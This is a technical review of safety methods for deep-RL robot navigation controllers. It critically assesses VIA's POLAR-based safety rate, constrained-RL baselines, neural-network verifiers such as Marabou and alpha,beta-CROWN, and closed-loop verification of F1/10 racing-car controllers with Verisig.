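ReLU, a common activation function, outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. For x between −1 and 1, the straight line (x + 1)/2 is never below ReLU and at most 0.5 above it. POLAR lowers the line by 0.25 and adds an interval of ±0.25 to cover the remaining error. Using a quadratic instead of a line halves the interval to ±0.125.

VIA uses a faster version of POLAR from *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). ReLU passes a neuron's range on unchanged if it is all positive and returns 0 if it is all negative, so neither case needs an approximation. Skipping the approximation in these cases cut the average computing time in their test from 128.5 to 6.7 seconds.

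No error within the stated size can produce a command outside the resulting bounds, but the bounds may be wider than necessary and apply to only one observation at a time. The intervals also widen as the network grows, so He and colleagues limited the hidden layers to 26 units, compared with 256 in CeDR-Nav's controller. Even so, calculating the bounds for each state took 2.5 seconds on a server processor with ten threads, which is much too slow to do while driving.

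Huang and colleagues designed POLAR to follow a controlled system over many steps. Dong and colleagues used it this way on a TD3 controller that docks an underwater robot, but from some starting points the calculated set of possible positions grew so quickly that it touched the dock. The calculation also requires a full model of the robot and its surroundings. VIA uses POLAR only to calculate the network's response at each step.

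### From command bounds to a safety rate

VIA judges a state by testing nine commands, which combine the lowest, middle and highest v with the lowest, middle and highest ω. It simulates each command for one control step on a map of the obstacles. The state counts as safe if no command brings the robot within 0.4 metres of an obstacle, the collision threshold. The safety rate is the share of recorded states that count as safe.

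He and colleagues compared VIA with six other methods, all rebuilt on TD3 with the same small network. The six include SAC-Lagrangian and RCPO, which limit the average cost; WCSAC, which limits CVaR but assumes that costs follow a normal distribution; and CVaR-CPO, which VIA adapts.

| Method | Success | Collisions | Average cost | Safety rate, all states | Safety rate, collision episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
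| TD3 | 76.7% | 15.0% | not given | 98.4% | 85.2% |
| TD7 | 78.0% | 12.0% | not given | 95.1% | 84.7% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 64.0% | 36.0% | 3.52 | 94.3% | 86.4% |
| RCPO | 90.0% | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% | 91.7% |
| WCSAC | 88.0% | 12.0% | 1.79 | 95.6% | 88.1% |
| CVaR-CPO | 76.0% | 24.0% | 3.22 | 94.1% | 87.2% |
| VIA | 98.3% | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% | 94.4% |

VIA performed best, but the test was small. Each evaluation had 50 drives per method, from five training runs on ten fixed routes. VIA collided in about one of those drives, RCPO in about two and plain TD3 in seven or eight. The difference between VIA and RCPO could easily be due to chance, but VIA's advantage over plain TD3 is probably real.

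The paper credits the CVaR limit, but the table only weakly supports this. RCPO limits only the average and had fewer collisions than WCSAC and CVaR-CPO, which both limit CVaR. CVaR-CPO did worse than plain TD3. The other methods also used their original papers' recommended settings, which may not suit this task or a TD3 version.

Changing α within VIA gives better evidence. When CVaR covered the worst 90% of episodes, which is close to a plain average, 12% of drives ended in a collision. The collision rate fell to 10% when CVaR covered the worst half and to 1.7% when it covered the worst tenth.

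### What the safety rate misses

Episodes that ended in a collision still had safety rates of 85% to 94%, because the test covers only one step. VIA's reachable action sets were on average 0.019 m/s wide in speed and 0.087 rad/s wide in turning rate. Over a tenth of a second, those ranges change the robot's position by about 2 mm and its heading by half a degree, so the nine simulated motions are almost identical. A state therefore fails only when the robot is about to cross the collision threshold anyway. If a robot crashes after 35 steps and only the last two states fail, the episode scores 94%.

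The overall safety rate also gives crashes little weight, because they end episodes early. Suppose nine drives reach the goal in 90 steps each, with every state passing, and a tenth drive crashes after 20 steps. Even if all 20 of those states fail, the safety rate is 810/830, or 97.6%, which is higher than RCPO's 97.4%.

In the experiment, plain TD3 also had a higher overall safety rate than RCPO (98.4% against 97.4%), although it collided almost four times as often. He et al. instead highlight that RCPO had a lower average cost than VIA but also a lower safety rate, and they conclude that the safety rate shows risks that average cost misses. But the collision rate, measured on the same drives without POLAR, already shows VIA doing better than RCPO.

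The calculation also fixes the budget input at u, but in training the budget changes at every step and reaches 2.7 times u after 100 steps without a cost. If the robot updates the budget the same way while driving, the command bounds no longer cover the inputs the network receives.

The physical tests give the clearest evidence against relying on the safety rate. The researchers put the VIA controller on a Clearpath Jackal in a laboratory laid out like the simulation and ran 500 trials. The robot reached the goal in 90.0% of them and collided in 8.0%, or 40 trials. If the trials were independent, the true collision rate in that room is probably between 6% and 11%. Collisions were almost five times as frequent as in simulation, yet the safety rate barely changed, from 99.1% to 99.2%.

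He and colleagues take the steady rate as a sign that the controller kept its safety margins on the real robot, but it more likely means that the calculation left out whatever caused the extra collisions. They attribute the lower success rate partly to sensor noise and motor delays, but the calculation allows for input errors of only 0.01 and assumes that the wheels carry out each command at once. The paper also gives no collision rates for the other methods on the real robot, so it is unclear whether the CVaR limit helped there.

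The researchers' guarantee covers only the range of commands, and they describe the collision check as "not a formal proof of closed-loop safety". A developer could make the check more demanding by also checking, as DWA does, whether the robot could still brake in time after each of the nine commands. Using the scanner's measured errors and reporting the share of drives in which every state passes would also help.

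### Learning from recorded crashes

A developer who has driving logs can also train on past crashes. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* used 200,000 recorded steps, 90% from successful drives and 10% from drives that ended in a crash. The critics learned from all the steps, but the controller imitated only those from successful drives, giving more weight to the ones the critics rated highly. A controller that also imitates crash data copies some of the commands that drove the robot into a wall.

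In three simulated rooms, this controller collided in 10.9% of runs. The same algorithm collided in 12.3% of runs without crash data, and in 14.8% when crash data was mixed in for both the critics and the controller. The 1.4-point improvement over the version without crash data is within the variation between repeated tests. In the hardest room, the best controller collided in 25% of runs.

Compared with simple mixing, the method not only kept crash records separate from the others but also used a smaller share of them in training. Crashes made up 10% of the data but only 1.5% of the records in each critic update with the separated data. This smaller share may explain part of the improvement.

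TD3 already has this separation, because its actor learns about crashes only through the critics. The open question is how often to sample crashes. An earlier experiment with low-reward records suggests that sampling crashes more often can help.

TD3 uses the lower of two reward estimates to avoid overestimating reward. A separate cost critic should instead err on the high side, because taking the lower of two collision estimates would understate the danger. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) therefore trains its cost critic to overestimate the chance of failure, and uses it to steer the robot away from risky commands while it explores. Another option is to train the network together with a filter that corrects its commands, as *DiffCVaR* (2026) does for robots in crowds.

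Developers can also make the training environment harder in stages. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Curriculum Learning for Safe Mapless Navigation*, used PPO to train a robot first in a nearly empty room, then with a U-shaped wall, and finally in a cluttered arena. Before each move to a harder room, they froze another layer so that the network would keep what it had learned. This lowered the collision rate by about 10 percentage points compared with training only in the cluttered arena, but the gain disappeared without the freezing.

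All these methods can make collisions rarer, but none guarantees how the trained network will behave. A cost limit constrains averages over the episodes sampled in training, so the final network may still respond badly to an observation that never came up. Marzari and colleagues found such responses when they checked their networks against five rules, such as turning right when there are obstacles ahead and to the left. Even the networks trained in stages broke each rule for 5% to 10% of the inputs that rule covered. Finding out whether a network ever breaks such a rule requires an exact proof based on the trained weights rather than the training method.

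## Proving properties of the trained network

A neural-network verifier is a program that looks for such a proof. The developer gives it the trained network, a range for each input, and the opposite of the property the network should have. If the robot is supposed to stay below 0.25 m/s near a wall, the verifier looks for an input within the ranges that would make the robot drive at 0.25 m/s or faster. It can find such an input, called a counterexample, prove that none exists, or run out of time without an answer. Research papers label the first result SAT, because some input satisfies the unwanted condition, and the second UNSAT.

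Driving tests and random searches can only produce counterexamples. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach falsification and classes it among the methods that give weaker guarantees than a proof.

### Cases, bounds and splits

A TD3 actor usually has ReLU units in its hidden layers, and each one is either on (its input is positive) or off. Once the verifier has fixed every unit as on or off, everything before the final tanh is a linear formula, and standard methods can find its highest value exactly. But two layers of 16 units have 2³², or about 4.3 billion, on/off combinations, and two layers of 256 have 2⁵¹², far too many to check one by one.

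Verifiers avoid most of these cases by computing bounds first. If a unit's input lies between 0.3 and 2 for every allowed scan, the unit is always on and needs no second case. For a unit that could be on or off, the verifier encloses the ReLU curve between straight lines and uses those lines to compute bounds on the output. If the output bounds satisfy the property, the proof is complete. VIA uses POLAR, which computes such bounds differently.

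If the bounds don't prove the property, the verifier splits the problem in two. It can fix one unit to be on in one half and off in the other, or it can cut the range of an input in half. Each half allows fewer inputs, so its bounds are tighter. The verifier keeps splitting until it has proved the property in every part or found a counterexample in one of them.

Results from a yearly contest between verifiers indicate how much splitting adds. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 186 queries about ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. A deliberately simple entry, which searched for counterexamples and then computed bounds without splitting, settled 92 of the queries. Three verifiers that also used splitting settled all 186.

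### A speed rule for a TD3 actor

For a LiDAR robot, a useful property limits the speed when something is close in front. Let r be the front reading, measured from the robot's centre, R the robot's radius and Δt the time between commands. The rule is

if r ≤ d, then v Δt ≤ d − R.

With a radius of 0.2 metres, d = 0.225 metres and ten commands a second, the speed must not exceed 0.25 m/s. The other inputs can take any value in their normal ranges, so a proof covers every side reading and goal position.

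The speed is the output of a tanh, which, unlike ReLU, is not piecewise linear. With the scaling that Cimurs and colleagues use, v = 0.25 × (1 + tanh z), where z is the input to the tanh. Because tanh always increases with z, the speed is at most 0.25 m/s exactly when z is at most 0, so the verifier can check this limit using z alone. A rule that combines speed and turning rate needs bounds on the tanh itself, which some current verifiers can compute.

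At a reading of 21 cm the robot has only 1 cm left, but this rule still allows 0.25 m/s, or 2.5 cm per step. The stricter version requires v Δt ≤ r − R for every reading r, which compares an output (v) with an input (r). The verifiers' older standard file format couldn't express that comparison, so developers added a connection to the network that copied the input to the output. The format's successor, VNN-LIB 2.0, came out in 2026 to remove such limits.

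Both versions also leave out braking distance. If the robot brakes at a rate a, the condition becomes v Δt + v²/(2a) ≤ d − R. For a fixed d, this is still just a speed limit. With a = 2 m/s², the limit in the example falls from 0.25 to 0.17 m/s.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network has two inputs. The first, s, is the free space in front as a fraction of 2.5 cm, so it runs from 0 at contact to 1 at a reading of 22.5 cm. The second, g, is the goal's direction, from −1 on the right to 1 on the left. The network has two hidden units:

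h₁ = ReLU(s + g), h₂ = ReLU(s − g), z = h₁ + h₂ − 3.

The property holds if z never exceeds 0.

1. Both s + g and s − g lie between −1 and 2, so each unit outputs at most 2. The bound on z is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, which proves nothing.
2. That bound is too high because h₁ reaches 2 only with the goal on the far left and h₂ only with it on the far right. The verifier therefore splits the range of g at 0.
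3. With the goal on the left, s + g is at most 2 and s − g at most 1, so z is at most 0. The other half is a mirror image. The property holds for every allowed input.

Checking each combination of units on and off gives the exact maximum of z. If both are on, z = 2s − 3, which is at most −1. If only one is on, z = s + g − 3 or s − g − 3, which is also at most −1, and if both are off, z = −3. The robot's real top speed in this range is therefore about 0.06 m/s.

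Suppose further training changes the −3 to −1.5. With both units on, z = 2s − 1.5, which reaches 0.5 at s = 1. The verifier can return the counterexample s = 1 and g = 0, which represents a wall 22.5 cm away with the goal straight ahead. The network commands 0.37 m/s, which would carry the robot 3.7 cm in one step, but it has only 2.5 cm of room.

Even the original network breaks the stricter rule, though only within about 1 mm of the wall. Tanh never reaches −1, so the speed never reaches 0, and so any controller with this output layer breaks the rule at the moment of contact. Treating every command below 1 cm/s as a stop fixes the problem here.

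### 780 controllers with good training scores

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) ran a verifier called Marabou on 780 controllers for the Turtlebot3, a small research robot. They trained the controllers with DDQN (a version of Deep Q-Network), Reinforce and PPO, using 52 random seeds for each algorithm and keeping five checkpoints per seed. Every controller had succeeded in at least 96% of its training runs.

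Each network received seven LiDAR readings, 30° apart and limited to 1 metre, plus the goal's angle and distance. It had two hidden layers of 16 units and scored three actions: drive 5 cm forward, turn 30° left, or turn 30° right. The robot took the highest-scoring action.

Three of the six properties concern collisions. In these cases, an obstacle is within 18.5 cm, either straight ahead or 30° to one side, and all other readings are at least 20 cm, so the robot has room to turn. If the controller drives forward anyway, the robot hits the obstacle within two steps. The other three properties concern turning on the spot forever. The table shows the number of controllers, out of 260 per algorithm, for which Marabou found a counterexample.

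| Behaviour found | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives at an obstacle straight ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Drives at an obstacle ahead and to the left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Drives at an obstacle ahead and to the right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| Alternates between right and left turns | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Spins left | 56 | 5 | 26 |
| Spins right | 56 | 120 | 30 |

Of the controllers, 752 violated at least one collision property and 778 violated at least one of the six properties. The only two that satisfied all six were trained with PPO.

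Amir and colleagues counted a collision violation only if the score for "forward" exceeded the other scores by a set margin, which was larger than the top score's lead in about three-quarters of ordinary decisions. The 752 controllers therefore made clear errors. But the margin also weakens the proofs. Proving that "forward" never leads by more than the margin does not rule out a smaller lead, and the robot acts on the highest score however small its lead. The two controllers that passed could therefore still have weaker violations.

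The researchers also used Marabou to measure how cautious each controller was. They varied the distance to an obstacle straight ahead to find the shortest distance at which the controller would still drive forward. This was about 42 cm for one controller and about 88 cm for the other. The more cautious controller could have trouble reaching a goal close to a wall.

Some controllers lost a good property as training continued. Amir and colleagues compared the five checkpoints from each seed and found 21 cases with DDQN, 10 with Reinforce and one with PPO in which an earlier checkpoint provably never spun in one direction but a later one did. A proof therefore applies only to the weights that the verifier checked, and the developer has to repeat it after any further training.

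### How the verifier finds endless turning

To find a loop, the verifier has to examine several steps at once. The query contains one copy of the network per step and has to link each scan to the next. Without a map, the next scan is normally unknown. Amir and colleagues solved this by making the angle between rays equal to the robot's turning angle. When the robot turns right, the readings

(l₁, l₂, …, l₇) become (l₂, l₃, …, l₈),

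so only one of them is new. The goal's distance stays the same, and its angle changes by 30°.

The shortest loop is a right turn followed by a left turn. The robot then has its original heading and scan, so a deterministic controller repeats both turns until something in the room moves. A full spin takes twelve turns, so checking for one requires twelve copies of the network. All the readings come from one ring of twelve distances, which leaves 14 unknowns (those distances and the goal's distance and starting angle) instead of 108. Every distance in the ring is at least 20 cm, so no obstacle forces the robot to keep turning.

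Collision queries took seconds, two-step loops took minutes, and full spins usually took hours. About 29% of the spin queries had not finished after 12 hours, so the number of spinning controllers may be higher than the table shows. The method also can't find the dead-end loop described earlier, in which the robot drives in and out of an alcove, because driving forward changes every reading in ways that can't be predicted within the query.

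### Checking the counterexamples

Amir and colleagues ran controllers on a physical Turtlebot and confirmed that those with counterexamples misbehaved, so the violations are not only theoretical. They don't report how many counterexamples they tried, so the share that a real robot would reproduce is unknown.

They also compared Marabou with a gradient search, which starts from one input and repeatedly changes it to raise the score for "forward". On the three collision properties, the search found 1,421 violations and Marabou found 2,126. The search missed 47% of the violations in DDQN controllers, 12% in Reinforce controllers and 42% in PPO controllers.

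However, the search was weak. It started only from the middle of the allowed ranges and took 40 steps of 0.01, so it could change each input by at most 0.4. The goal's angle ran from 0 to 1, so the search could not reach the outermost tenth at either end. Stronger searches can do much better. In VNN-COMP 2026, the simple entry's gradient search found all 662 known counterexamples in a set of 1,080 queries about text classifiers, though only 38 of 47 for the aircraft networks. It makes sense to run a quick search first and use the verifier on the queries where the search finds no counterexample, because only the verifier can prove that none exists.

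### What carries over to TD3

None of the 780 controllers used TD3, so the study can't show how many TD3 controllers would fail. Its three algorithms differ enough to make any guess unreliable.

The method of checking collisions carries over to TD3 because a verifier works on the trained weights, regardless of which algorithm produced them. TD3 is slightly simpler in one respect, since its actor is already deterministic. PPO and Reinforce normally choose actions at random from a distribution, so Amir and colleagues had to treat the controllers trained with them as deterministic. For a continuous controller, the condition "chooses forward" becomes a speed limit like the one above.

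The test for endless turning is harder to transfer to the controller of Cimurs and colleagues. At ten commands a second, the robot can turn by any angle up to 5.7° per step, while its groups of rays are 8.6° wide, so the readings don't line up from one step to the next. The robot also creeps forward as it turns.

A high success rate in training doesn't rule out errors in a TD3 controller either. With all three algorithms, networks with a success rate of 96% or more in training still had errors, which a verifier usually found within seconds. Few developers make this check, and He et al. describe formal verification as underexplored in reinforcement learning for robot navigation.

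### From a violation to a danger

A counterexample shows that the network gives a bad command for some input. How dangerous the robot is also depends on whether that input can occur and how often, if ever, the robot would reach a state that produces it.

With seven rays 30° apart, almost any combination of readings is possible, because someone could place a post on each ray at any distance. Most such arrangements would be very unusual in an office. With 720 rays around a full circle, a counterexample could alternate between 0.2 and 3 metres from one ray to the next, which would require posts less than about 3.5 mm wide. If the network receives several past scans, a counterexample could include a wall that jumps a metre from one scan to the next.

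A developer can exclude such inputs by limiting how much neighbouring readings may differ. But a thin table leg or a faulty ray can also make one reading differ sharply from the next. If the query excludes strange scans, the proof does not cover sensor failures.

The robot may also never reach the situation in the counterexample. The collision queries start with an obstacle less than 18.5 cm away. A controller that always turns away at half a metre wouldn't get that close unless someone put the robot there or stepped in front of it. Proving whether the robot can reach that situation requires analysing whole trajectories, with a model of the robot's motion as well as the network.

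One violation also doesn't show how often the controller fails. The controllers in the study had failed in at most 4% of their training runs, yet nearly all of them had counterexamples. A sensible next step is to start simulated runs at and around the counterexample and count the collisions. If the robot crashes from a range of nearby positions, the developer has found a real fault and can add those positions to training.

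It is just as risky to infer from a proof of the speed rule that the robot is safe. The proof covers only the command for a given reading, and the reading may be wrong. If the scanner measures 3 metres through a glass door, the network's command can satisfy the rule and the robot can still hit the glass. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) notes more generally that checking inputs against outputs is not enough, because each command changes what the controller receives next.

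### Measuring how much of the input is unsafe

A yes-or-no answer doesn't help a developer choose between controllers when nearly every one has a counterexample. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2020) instead measures the violation rate, the share of a property's input range in which the network violates that property. Its program splits the range into smaller and smaller boxes, labels each one safe or unsafe once the bounds on the network's output allow, and adds up the sizes of the unsafe boxes. This takes longer than finding one counterexample because the program has to classify the whole range.

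To save time, the program estimates the bounds for each box by running the network on a few random points. In one test over a whole input range, the output actually varied by 0.0091. An exact interval method estimated 11, more than a thousand times too wide, while 20 random points gave 0.0063. The sampled estimate is much closer but too small, so sampling can miss a violation and can't serve as a proof. On three properties of the aircraft networks, the resulting rates were within 1 percentage point of the exact ones, and the program was about five times as fast on average.

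They then followed Turtlebot controllers through training with Rainbow, another relative of Deep Q-Network. Two rules specified which way the robot should turn when obstacles were close in front and to one side. Late in training, the controllers obeyed these rules on a smaller share of inputs, but the success rate stayed high and so did not reveal the change. The robot was learning shorter routes that passed closer to obstacles.

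The violation rate can be misleading because, as Corsi and colleagues stress, it is not a collision probability: some inputs occur far more often than others. The altered network from the hand calculation breaks the speed rule in 28% of its input range, but a robot slowly approaching a wall enters that range at its far edge, where s is close to 1, and there the network breaks the rule for every goal direction.

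Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, use the violation rate as a penalty during training. Calculating it exactly would be too slow to repeat so often, so they too estimate it from random points. When the robot collides in a state that no existing rule covers, the program adds a rule against repeating that action in a small box of states around it. In mapless navigation tests, their robots behaved more safely than those trained with ordinary collision costs. The actions were discrete, but the researchers note that such rules also work with continuous ones.

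Sampling, like driving tests, cannot rule out rare failures. If 1,000 random points show no violation, up to about 0.3% of the input range could still be unsafe, at 95% confidence. An exact method can list the box-shaped regions of the input range that are unsafe, and a run-time filter can take over from the network whenever the robot's observation falls inside one.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

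Verifiers have become much faster since the first work on the aircraft networks, when a single query took seconds to days and some never finished. The 2026 contest allowed 116 seconds per query, and the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, needed only about two seconds for many queries. The contest has also grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of queries, while the 2026 results cover 13 verifiers and 30 sets. In the main part of the 2026 contest, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 queries and the runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

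| Type of network | Parameters | Inputs | Most queries solved by one verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| Text classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Image classification, seven layers of 250 units | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 152 of 180 |
| Image classification, VGG16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

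The difficulty of verifying a network depends on how much its inputs can vary as well as on its size. The VGG16 queries cover changes to a given image, some of them to a single pixel. The speed rule for a TD3 actor covers the full ranges of the side readings and the goal, so many more units could be either on or off. An actor with 23 inputs and two layers of 256 units has about 72,000 parameters, well within the sizes in the table, but those results don't guarantee that a verifier would finish on it.

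Training a smaller network makes verification more likely to succeed. Amir and colleagues cut their hidden layers from the 64 units of an earlier design to 16, because the smaller controllers performed about as well and were faster to verify.

Verifiers also make mistakes. In the main part of the 2026 contest, eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including α,β-CROWN, which did so once. The organisers can catch a false proof only if another verifier finds a counterexample or they know the answer in advance. On one set of 200 image queries, the verifier ACT reported 200 proofs and α,β-CROWN reported 123, and it isn't clear from the scores whether all 200 are right. Ladner and colleagues name a long-term goal of requiring verifiers to produce proofs that others can check. Until then, running a second verifier is a sensible precaution.

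Rounding can also cause errors. Many verifiers calculate with exact numbers, but the robot's computer rounds at every step, so a verifier can be wrong about an output very close to the limit. The contest organisers therefore run the network on each counterexample, and count it against another verifier's proof only if the output breaks the property. A developer should do the same with the software that runs on the robot. For proofs, the developer can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stricter limit, such as 0.249 m/s when the robot needs 0.25 m/s.

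## Verifying the robot, sensor and controller together

VIA's nine-command test checks only one step ahead, so it can miss a collision that the robot can no longer avoid. Suppose a robot is driving at 1 m/s towards a wall 0.2 metres away and can brake at 2 m/s². In the next tenth of a second it moves at most 0.1 metres, so a one-step check finds no collision. But the robot needs 0.25 metres to stop, so it will hit the wall whatever command the network outputs.

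A robot's journey is safe only if each step is safe and leaves the robot in a state from which the next step is also safe. Closed-loop verification checks this by following a set of states through the cycle of sensing, control and motion.

1. Choose a set of starting states, such as every position in a 20 cm strip.
2. Use a sensor model to find every scan the robot could receive from those states.
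3. Bound the commands the network could give for those scans.
4. Use a motion model to find a set that contains every state the robot could reach by the next command.
5. If this set touches an obstacle, the proof fails. Otherwise, go back to step 2 with the new set.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) calls the resulting sequence of sets a forward reachable tube. Computing each set exactly is usually intractable, so the program computes a larger set that is certain to contain it. If the tube stays clear of the walls, so does the modeled robot. If the tube touches a wall, the robot may be unsafe, or the computed sets may be too large.

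### How the sets grow

A small example shows how quickly this happens. A car drives down a corridor at 1 m/s, y metres to the left of the centre line and pointing θ radians to the left. Ten times a second, the controller sets the turning rate to −(2y + 3θ), which steers the car back to the centre. For small angles, each step gives

new y = y + 0.1θ,  new θ = 0.7θ − 0.2y.

The car starts within 10 cm of the centre, pointing straight ahead. The simplest program stores only a range for y and a range for θ, which together form a box. If y lies within ±Y and θ within ±Θ, the next box has

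new Y = Y + 0.1Θ,  new Θ = 0.7Θ + 0.2Y.

The minus sign has become a plus because the box includes every combination of y and θ, even a car far to the left and still pointing left. The real controller would already have turned that car to the right.

| Time | Actual range of y | Box from the whole start | Each box from ten smaller starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | ±10 cm | ±10 cm | ±1 cm |
| 1 s | ±5.9 cm | ±15 cm | ±1.5 cm |
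| 3 s | ±0.8 cm | ±44 cm | ±4.4 cm |
| 5 s | ±0.1 cm | ±133 cm | ±13 cm |
| 7 s | ±0.01 cm | ±396 cm | ±40 cm |

In a corridor 1.5 metres wide, the car must stay within 45 cm of the centre line to keep 0.3 metres from both walls. The single box exceeds this limit after 3.1 seconds, although every possible car is then within 1 cm of the centre. Splitting the starting positions into ten strips, each 2 cm wide, and following each strip separately proves that the car stays within the limit for all 7 seconds. If the starting heading were also uncertain, splitting both position and heading into ten would require 100 separate proofs.

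This growth is called the wrapping effect. Taylor models, which POLAR also uses, reduce it by tracking how y and θ vary together. In this example they would give the actual range. Real cars and networks are not linear, so each step adds a small error interval, and these intervals still accumulate.

### A dozen racing-car controllers

*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) applied closed-loop verification to controllers for the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car. Of the 12 controllers in the main group, six were trained with TD3 and six with its predecessor, DDPG. Each network took 21 LiDAR distances and chose a steering angle of up to 15° either way, ten times a second. The fixed throttle gave a top speed of about 2.4 m/s. The reward was 10 points per step, and a crash deducted 100 points. A small penalty for hard steering was meant to produce smooth controllers that would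 be easier to verify.

The motion model described a car with front steering and no wheel slip. The sensor model calculated each distance from the car's pose and the corridor walls. If a wall is d metres away and a ray makes an angle β with the shortest line to it, the reading is

d / cos β.

When a ray is almost parallel to the wall, a small uncertainty in heading causes a large uncertainty in the distance reading. With a wall 0.75 metres away, changing β from 80° to 81° lengthens the reading by 48 cm. Near a corner, the uncertainty may also leave open which wall a ray hits, and the program then has to follow each possibility as a separate branch.

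The researchers used a tool called Verisig, which rewrites the network as a set of differential equations and joins them to the equations for the car. This works because tanh satisfies a simple differential equation (its slope is 1 − tanh²). Another program, Flow*, then computes Taylor models for the whole system. This version of Verisig accepted only smooth activation functions, so it could not have checked an ordinary TD3 actor with ReLU units.

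The car started anywhere in a strip 20 cm wide in the middle of a corridor and drove for 7 seconds, long enough to take a right-hand turn. Ivanov and colleagues tried to prove that it never came within 0.3 metres of a wall. They divided the strip into pieces 0.5 cm wide and used smaller pieces if the proof failed. They also tried four TD3 controllers with more rays.

| Algorithm | Units per layer | Rays | Verified | Width of pieces | Average time per piece |
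|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 64 | 21 | 2 of 3 | 0.2 cm | 1.1 hours |
| DDPG | 128 | 21 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| TD3 | 64 | 21 | 3 of 3 | 0.5 cm | 1.3–2.4 hours |
| TD3 | 128 | 21 | 2 of 3 | 0.5 cm | 1.0–1.7 hours |
| TD3 | 64 | 41 | 98 of 100 pieces | 0.2 cm | 3.3 hours |
| TD3 | 128 | 41 | 0 of 1 | – | – |
| TD3 | 64 and 128 | 61 | 0 of 2 | – | – |

Verification was therefore limited to about 40 rays, while the car's scanner has 1,081. Even that proof was incomplete, because two of the 100 pieces were still running after 24 hours. None of the failed attempts showed that a controller was unsafe. In one case the software crashed, and in the others the researchers stopped it after 10 hours on the smallest pieces.

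Bounding the network took only about a tenth of the computing time. Most of the rest went on the car and sensor models, so a faster network verifier alone would have saved little time. A controller's sensitivity to its starting point mattered more for verification than the size of its network. The two 128-unit TD3 networks that Verisig handled were quicker to verify than two of the three 64-unit ones. The paper plots simulated runs for two of the DDPG controllers, one that needed smaller pieces and one that Verisig couldn't verify, and each followed very different paths from slightly different starting points.

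### The same controllers on the real car

Ivanov and colleagues then drove the car in a real corridor with the same dimensions as the modelled one. They ran each of the 12 controllers ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times with the surfaces exposed. A run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall, which is a weaker requirement than staying 0.3 metres away. This table combines the run counts with the verification results.

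| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces exposed |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, verified (2) | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG, not verified (4) | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3, verified (5) | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3, not verified (1) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

With the surfaces covered, 109 of 120 runs (91%) were safe. The verified controllers were safe in 91% of runs and the others in 90%, so the counts don't support the paper's conclusion that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour in this setting. The counts do show that the model was fairly accurate without reflections.

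With the surfaces exposed, only 76 of 120 runs were safe. The two verified DDPG controllers crashed in 18 of their 20 runs and did worse than the unverified DDPG controllers.

The crashes are consistent with Verisig's proof, which shows that the car stays clear of the walls if the motion model and the sensor model are correct. The sensor model has every ray return the true distance to a wall. On the real car, a reflected ray appeared as open space, so the network received scans that the proof did not account for. This explanation is convincing because the same two controllers were safe in 18 of the 20 covered runs, which took place in the same corridor with most of the reflections gone. The researchers attribute the remaining crashes to LiDAR faults too.

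Simulations also reproduced the failures. With five rays missing at random near the corner, one of the verified DDPG controllers was safe in only 24% of runs, while two verified TD3 controllers were safe in 75% and 83%. Neither algorithm produced a controller that could handle the missing rays when trained to do so.

Each of the six TD3 controllers was safe in nine of ten runs with the surfaces exposed, and no DDPG controller was safe in more than eight. A difference this consistent is unlikely to be chance, but the study doesn't explain it, and the tests covered only one corner.

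### Putting the reflections into the proof

Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, tried to correct the sensor model. They estimated the real car's pose at each moment in 115 recorded runs, then trained a network to predict from the pose which of the 21 rays would be reflected. The new sensor model calculates the ideal scan and replaces the readings for those rays with the scanner's maximum range.

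They also trained a second network, a denoiser, to turn a scan with reflections back into an ideal one before it reaches the controller. The loop then contains three networks, and Verisig has to bound the outputs of all three at every step. The controller was one of the verified TD3 networks with 64 units per layer.

Verisig proved that the car, starting anywhere in a 20 cm strip, takes the corner without a crash. The property also required the car to be a set distance down the next corridor after 7 seconds, so a car that stopped would have failed. The proof was split into 8,236 pieces that took about three hours each on average, or roughly 2.8 years of computing in total, spread over many processors. The same controller had needed about 1/270 as much computing without reflections. Uncertainty about whether a ray would be reflected added branches to those already needed for different walls.

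This proof still depends on how well the new model predicts reflections. The version used in the proof labelled every ray correctly in 87% of the scans it was trained on. Waite and colleagues had too little data for a separate test set. They also simulated all 12 original controllers with the predicted reflections and no denoiser. The TD3 controller in the proof was safe in 92% of simulated runs, compared with 90% of runs on the real car. For one DDPG controller, 88% of simulated runs were safe, but only 40% of the real ones were.

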